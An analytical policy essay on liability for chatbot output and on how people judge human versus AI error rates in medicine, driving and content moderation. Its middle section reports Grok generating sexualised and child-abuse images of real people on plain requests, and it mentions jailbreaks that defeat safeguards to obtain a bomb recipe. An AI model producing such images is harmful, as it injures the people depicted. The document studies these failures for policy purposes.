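In China, Article 9 of the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, gives a chatbot's provider the legal responsibility of a "producer of online information content". Chinese rules from 2020 use the same term for anyone who makes, copies or publishes content online, and they forbid producers from making illegal content. The provider therefore has the same legal position as the author of a post on Weibo.

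This changes less in China than it would in the US or the EU, because Chinese platforms already have to look for illegal posts. They must review what users publish, stop and delete anything illegal they find, keep records and report to the authorities. The authorities shut the microblog Fanfou over its users' posts, even though it only hosted them. Article 9 could still make companies more cautious about chatbots, since a producer can't blame a user for writing the words. But it can't fully explain why Chinese limits on posts and chatbots differ, because hosts also face ruinous penalties.

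The Measures also allow for some failure. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example by retraining it), and report the matter. A draft from April 2023 gave companies three months to stop a model from repeating such output, but the final text has no deadline. Neither article contains a failure rate. The 5% limit on answering forbidden questions comes from the later national standard.

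### Grok as host and generator

Grok began editing photos in public replies on X in December 2024, at first only for paying users, and X opened image generation to everyone a year later, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Users asked it to undress people in photos, and xAI restricted the feature on 8 January 2026. Vergnolle (2026) says in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors, CyberScoop reported.

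Regulators used several kinds of law against the two companies.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year | Digital Services Act |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Began investigating X | Online Safety Act |
| 16 January | California's attorney general | Demanded that xAI stop making and distributing such images | State law |
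| 26 January | European Commission | Began investigating X | Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | UK Information Commissioner | Began investigating X and xAI | Data protection law |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists what the Online Safety Act requires of X as a host. X must assess the risk of illegal content, take "proportionate measures" to keep people from encountering the worst kinds, and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

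The Act did much less about Grok as a generator. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images made by the separate Grok service. The Act generally leaves out a chatbot's images if users can't share them with each other through the service and the chatbot doesn't search the internet to make them. Pornographic images are an exception, but the rule for them only requires age checks. An illegal image in a public reply on X therefore came under the Act, but the same image in a private chat with Grok mostly did not. We would expect the reverse if the law were always stricter about a company's own output.

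Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaints, and had not reached a provisional decision. Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

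The American victims sued the company behind the generator. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 23 January, names xAI's companies as defendants and describes Grok as xAI's product. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Amy Miller, 2026) reports that three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March in a case that could test Section 230. In the proposed class action in San José, xAI has asked the judge to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. One of the four plaintiffs alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise childhood pictures of her. Those images never appeared on X, so rules for hosts would not have helped her.

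An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more such rules or better enforcement of the ones it already had. Better enforcement of the earlier rules may well have been enough for images on X, but a ban on the tools also covers images that nobody posts.

### The user's share of the blame

X first blamed the users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The lawyer Jess Miers has argued more generally that a chatbot's output depends entirely on what users ask for, so users should bear the liability. Miers conceded that this would be hard to prove in court, according to GZERO Media. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat the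 model and its user as co-creators, Reason reports.

The user's share of responsibility varies. Someone who spends a week on a jailbreak to get a bomb recipe bears much of it, and Miers reasonably objects to punishing a company whose sensible safeguards such a person defeated. This defence is much weaker for Grok, because a plain request such as "Remove her clothes" was enough. It is weaker still in *Walters*, where the user had not asked ChatGPT to invent a crime.

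Blaming the user also does not necessarily excuse the company. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without consent or to ask for one, but Ofcom has continued to investigate X. A company might still worry less about leaks if it expected users to pay part of the damages, or if courts accepted that a user who defeats its safeguards is solely responsible.

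### Care instead of a failure rate

None of these American, European or British laws sets a maximum leakage rate. They require reasonable care, proportionate measures or specific procedures. California's SB 243, for example, requires companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols and make certain disclosures, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*.

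Negligence law comes close to the cost rule. Under a famous test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would cut harmful answers from two to one per 100,000 conversations, and one harmful answer in 1,000 causes $1 million of damage. For a chatbot with a billion conversations a year, the safeguard would prevent 10,000 harmful answers and $10 million of damage, so leaving it out would be negligent. For a chatbot with a million conversations, it would prevent only $10,000 of damage, so leaving it out would be reasonable. The same leakage rate would be negligent in one case and reasonable in the other, which is a good reason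 for courts not to adopt a single tolerable rate.

Regulators sometimes agree numerical targets with a company, but these may not measure leakage. In May 2026 Ofcom accepted X's promise to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X could still meet both targets if it reviewed 85% of reports in one hour and took six days on average to review the rest. The targets don't cover posts that nobody reports, and X would meet them even if its reviewers wrongly cleared every reported post within an hour. X met the targets in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively it removed illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

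## How people judge human and machine errors: surveys and experiments

A hospital department in Copenhagen began using an AI program to diagnose arthritis of the knee from X-rays, and the program got the first patient wrong. Although it had erred 13% of the time in an earlier test, the team became more sceptical of the program than they had expected. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues then asked the department's staff what error rate would be acceptable (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 2023).

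If people forgive a human content reviewer's mistake but not a program's, a platform or regulator has a practical reason to be stricter with the program.

### Acceptable error rates in medicine and driving

At a morning meeting in February 2022, Danish researchers asked staff how often it was acceptable for radiologists and radiographers, and for AI models, to make mistakes when reporting on knee arthritis. The 44 respondents in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

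Human readers disagree with experts on 10% to 14% of such X-rays, close to the error rate the staff would accept from people. The rate they would accept from AI was about half the program's actual error rate. A department that enforced the AI limit would reject the program and go back to human readers who make about as many mistakes as the program does.

The result is fragile. Lenskjold and colleagues left out a 45th person, who accepted an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. That person may well have misread the question, but including their answers would make the averages about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference would then no longer be statistically significant. Everyone also answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. The poll counted every wrong diagnosis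 as a mistake, so it can't show whether the staff minded missed cases more than false alarms.

A larger Swedish survey separated the two. In 2025 Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public, of whom 45% and 31% replied. It described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain need emergency care, doing the same for sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, respondents learned how well people do it now. They then gave the largest number of cases that an AI could acceptably miss or refer unnecessarily. Both groups demanded more of AI than people currently achieve on all three tasks. These are the figures for chest pain:

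| | Emergencies missed, out of 100 | Unnecessary referrals, out of 100 patients who don't need one |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's current performance | 16 | 66 |
| Physicians' limit for AI | 5 | 50 |
| Public's limit for AI | 0 | 50 |

A missed emergency corresponds to a leak, and an unnecessary referral to a wrongly blocked post. Respondents wanted fewer of both, which moving a threshold alone cannot achieve.

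The survey is weaker evidence of a double standard than it looks, because it didn't ask how many missed emergencies people would accept from a nurse. The figure of 16 is nurses' actual miss rate, and someone shocked by it would presumably want nurses to do better too. It is also reasonable to expect a replacement to improve on what it replaces, as Meta promised its AI moderators would. The Danish poll is much smaller and less careful, but it did ask about both people and machines.

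We also can't apply the Swedish limits directly to moderation. Respondents would let an AI refer half of the patients who didn't need a referral, but a platform that removed half of all permissible posts would soon lose most of its users.

People seem to want even larger improvements from self-driving cars. Respondents to a survey cited in *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* expected them to be four to five times safer than cars with human drivers. If human drivers caused 100 deaths over some distance, self-driving cars would have to cause no more than 20 to 25 over the same distance. Again, the benchmark is how safely people actually drive, not how safely respondents think they should.

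Some of this strictness may come from a wish to stay in control. In a 2016 survey of 618 Americans, described in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, 45.8% preferred a car that couldn't drive itself at all, and 94.5% wanted a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, even in a car that could drive itself completely. Social media users have no comparable control to give up, since somebody else moderates the posts in any case.

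Professionals disagree about how good a machine has to be. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said an AI must match the best dermatologist's error rate before anyone uses it to support diagnosis. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interviews and similar research, found that some people wanted AI to work "flawlessly", while researchers tended to be suspicious of very high accuracy.

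The double standard may partly depend on how researchers ask about it. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease that damages central vision ranked ways of making decisions about their treatment that differed in several respects at once, rather than naming an acceptable error rate for AI. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. They cared little whether a person or an AI made the decision, and hardly at all whether the checker was human. Yet some patients commented that doctors shouldn't use AI at all. A direct question about AI may therefore pick up a general dislike of it that has much less influence when people have to choose between real benefits.

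### After the algorithm makes a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

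Later research complicates this result, according to the review in *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021). Researchers have found that people prefer human judgement in medicine and recruitment, but Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's. Castelo and colleagues (2019) suggest that the preference depends on whether a task seems objective or subjective. If so, people would be more likely to trust software to find swear words than to recognise hate speech.

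Reacting strongly to a single mistake can be rational. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that a new program errs 5% of the time, and a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw and errs 40% of the time. If the program misdiagnoses its first patient, the chance that it has the flaw rises from 10% to 47%. The same mistake by a colleague with thousands of good diagnoses would hardly change anyone's opinion of that colleague.

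This defence gets weaker as evidence about the program accumulates. The Copenhagen team already had test results, and some of Dietvorst's participants had seen the model outperform the person. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest other reasons for the staff's strictness, including fear for their jobs and the difficulty of explaining a program's errors. They also write that human colleagues build up goodwill, which leaves AI as "the asocial guy in the room". Goodwill explains why people forgive a colleague's error, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a misdiagnosed patient.

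### Removals by John and by ModerHate

Gonçalves and colleagues tested attitudes to moderators in April 2020 with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant saw a post containing either hate speech or swearing, and then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either an employee called John (Joost in the Netherlands, Pedro in Portugal) or an algorithm called ModerHate.

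Participants rated John, an employee, and ModerHate, an algorithm, about equally fair, legitimate and trustworthy for both hate speech and swearing. The results therefore did not support the idea that people want human judgement for subjective tasks. The researchers had expected the algorithm to seem less transparent, but participants rated it slightly more transparent than the employee when the notice gave no reason for the removal (4.90 against 4.66 on a seven-point scale). The difference disappeared when the notice gave a reason or referred people to the rules.

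Every participant in the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues saw a moderator remove a post that really was offensive. The experiment shows that people don't resent a machine for making a correct decision, which is only weak evidence about how they react to its mistakes. The researchers warn that a preference between human and machine moderators might appear when the outcome is uncertain.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing how people judge mistakes. The researchers showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each about divisive posts on subjects such as vaccination and electoral fraud. They chose at random whether each post had stayed up or come down, and also varied whether the decision supposedly came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants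 didn't learn until the end that the decisions were invented.

Participants rated each process on five questions, for a total of up to 25 points. Algorithms scored 0.78 points below contractors, well within the margin of error, and 1.81 points below expert panels, a difference larger than the margin of error. When participants compared the four processes directly, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial and 46% called the contractor the least impartial. They were more divided about trust, with 30% trusting the algorithm most and 34% trusting it least.

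Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. Because the outcomes were random, many people saw decisions they thought were wrong, which allows a rough test for algorithm aversion. If people punish algorithms more heavily for mistakes, disagreement should lower an algorithm's score more than the others' scores. On average, each one-point drop in agreement lowered the score by about 1.9 points. The estimated drop for algorithms was only 0.06 points larger (standard error 0.26). The sample is small, so the true penalty for algorithms could be up to about 30% larger than average, but there is no sign of the strong aversion found in studies of forecasting.

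One likely reason is that people rarely agree on what counts as a mistake in moderation, whereas a forecast can be checked against what happened. When a platform removes a disputed post about vaccines, some users think the removal was an error and others think it followed the rules, whether a person or a program made the decision.

*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* reports that among 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan, agreement with the outcome had the most consistent effect on whether they saw a moderation decision as legitimate. Whether an algorithm, a human moderator, a government agency or a civil society group made the decision mattered little. But when users could contest an algorithm's decision, its perceived legitimacy was highest among those who agreed with it and dropped sharply among those who didn't. A right of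 appeal may therefore make some people less willing to accept an algorithm's mistakes, perhaps because it prompts them to look for mistakes.

Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) found in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* that people trusted a moderation decision less, and saw less accountability in the system, when the moderator was an AI instead of other users. Nearly 400 participants spent two days on what they thought was a new social network, according to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*. They saw moderated comments that were either clearly harsh or ambiguous.

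This experiment was more realistic than a short survey, so it deserves some weight. But it compared AI with fellow users, while Gonçalves and colleagues compared AI with a company employee. People may trust their peers more than they trust either AI or employees. If so, the result doesn't show that a platform would lose trust by replacing paid reviewers with software, as Meta and TikTok are doing.

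### Which leaks people would accept

In Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar's *When AI moderates online content* (2022), 676 participants saw an AI, a person or both together classify posts involving hate speech or suicidal thoughts as "flagged" or "not flagged". An unflagged hateful post is close to what a user sees when content leaks through moderation. Overall, participants trusted AI as much as people. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, trust rose when people thought of machines as accurate and objective, and fell when they thought of them as unable to make subjective judgements. Penn State also reports that conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation, possibly because they distrust the media and social media companies.

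None of these moderation experiments asked participants how many forbidden posts a person or a program could acceptably miss, and trust after one decision doesn't measure that. Pan and colleagues included posts that stayed up, but their main analysis combines disagreement with those decisions and disagreement with removals. Users report leaks by flagging posts, so flags could show which leaks they mind, but researchers have paid little attention to how the type of moderator affects flagging, according to *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024).

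Users of the news site AOL were more willing to leave comments up than its professional moderators were, which suggests that users would tolerate some of what moderators count as leakage. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) analysed how 863 registered users judged ten real comments in five categories, including hate speech and threats to privacy. The users, who didn't know what the site's AI or its moderators had decided, would have left the comments up 66% of the time. The moderators had approved half of the comments, and the AI had published about 70%, subject to human review.

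Barnoy's totals also show that users would have left up the comments professionals had blocked about 62% of the time, only slightly less often than the comments professionals had approved (70%). A filter that followed the users' majority view would therefore leak heavily by the professionals' standard, but many users would not object.

In 35% of their decisions to leave a comment up, users agreed that it was uncivil but thought removing it went too far. They were tolerating the comment itself rather than a moderator's failure to notice it. The percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the survey used only two comments per category, showed them without the surrounding discussion, and was conducted by the company that runs the comment system. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the public wants no leakage at all.

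A direct test could use the Swedish survey's format. Researchers could tell some respondents that employees check posts and others that software does, and give both groups the same current error rates. Each group would state how many threats out of 100 it would accept the moderator missing, and how many harmless posts out of 1,000 it would accept being wrongly removed. Another group could answer the same questions about a chatbot that writes the threats itself. The existing experiments compare people and machines as moderators, so they can't show whether the public is less forgiving when a company's product writes the forbidden text.

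### Should machines have to meet a higher standard?

If people do judge machines more harshly than humans, they may be wrong to. Philosophers have mainly debated transparency. Some think AI systems should have to explain their decisions better than people do, while others think the same standard should apply to both. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) extend the debate to accuracy, arguing that it can be right to use a medical AI that makes more mistakes than the best doctor reasonably available, because the AI may be faster or cheaper.

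They use sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, to show why speed matters. It becomes about 8% more likely to kill with each hour of delay, and one program predicts it a median of five hours before symptoms appear. In their hypothetical comparison, doctors make ten mistakes in 100 diagnoses. Five patients die because the doctors miss the disease, and ten more die because a correct diagnosis comes too late. An AI makes 20 mistakes and misses ten patients, who die, but it catches the others in time, so ten patients die instead of 15.

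The same reasoning applies to moderation if the goal is to limit how often people see forbidden material. Suppose 100 forbidden posts would each get 1,000 views if nobody removed them. Human reviewers miss five, and the other 95 get 400 views each before a reviewer removes them, for a total of 43,000 views. A filter misses ten but blocks the rest immediately, for a total of 10,000 views. The filter's leakage rate is twice as high, but the forbidden posts get less than a quarter as many views.

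Mainz and colleagues add two conditions: delay must be very harmful, and unnecessary treatment must be acceptable compared with late treatment or none. Antibiotics usually do an individual patient little harm. Wrongly removing a joke may also do little harm if the platform soon restores it, but removing a true report of fraud just before an election could do a lot. The need for speed therefore supports a lower standard for some kinds of post but not others.

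They also argue that cheaper diagnosis frees money for other patients. One study they cite estimates that AI could save Singapore about $15 million a year on diabetic screening by 2050. But they accept lower accuracy only if the savings do more good elsewhere, and they recognise that many people would object to missing a few more stomach cancers to treat broken ankles slightly better. A platform could use this argument if it spent its savings on investigating threats, but its case would be much weaker if it kept the money, especially if most of the extra mistakes affected speakers of smaller languages.

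This may not be a lower standard at all. Doctors who diagnosed sepsis five hours earlier but made more mistakes would deserve the same allowance. Mainz and colleagues in effect judge both people and machines by how much good they do overall, and accuracy is only part of that. They have a good argument against demanding equal accuracy, but it doesn't show that machines deserve special leniency.

There are also good reasons to be stricter with machines. One is the shared blind spot, which lets people reuse a single gap many times. Another is that a program may be unable to learn from its mistakes. Lenskjold and colleagues note that approved medical programs are usually "locked", so they give the same answer to the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. This matters less for a moderation system that its owner can correct within hours. Both reasons depend on how each system works, so neither justifies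 a stricter limit for all machines.

A strict limit also does harm while people wait for a machine that meets it. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance and self-driving cars would cause 50. A rule that self-driving cars must be four times safer would keep the human drivers on the road, and 50 more people would die. Similarly, if a platform's reviewers missed 20% of threats and it rejected a filter that missed 15% because it wanted 5%, more threats would get through in the meantime. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* acknowledges that even a modestly accurate system can be useful if it reduces workloads or gives more people access to care.

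Often a person and a machine can be used together. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton criticises rules that imply the machine must be wrong whenever the two disagree. In its example, a doctor and a program each check moles for cancer with 90% accuracy but make different mistakes. Because a biopsy is a minor procedure and a missed cancer can be fatal, it may be best to do a biopsy if either one flags a mole.

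Suppose that 50 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, that the doctor and the program each get 10% of both kinds wrong, and that their errors are independent. The doctor alone would miss five cancers and order 95 unnecessary biopsies. Under the joint rule, they would miss an average of 0.5 cancers and order about 180 unnecessary biopsies. The total number of mistakes almost doubles, but most patients would surely prefer the joint rule. An AI laboratory could sensibly use the same rule for weapon instructions. It would be a poor choice for rude comments, particularly on a site whose users want to keep most of them.
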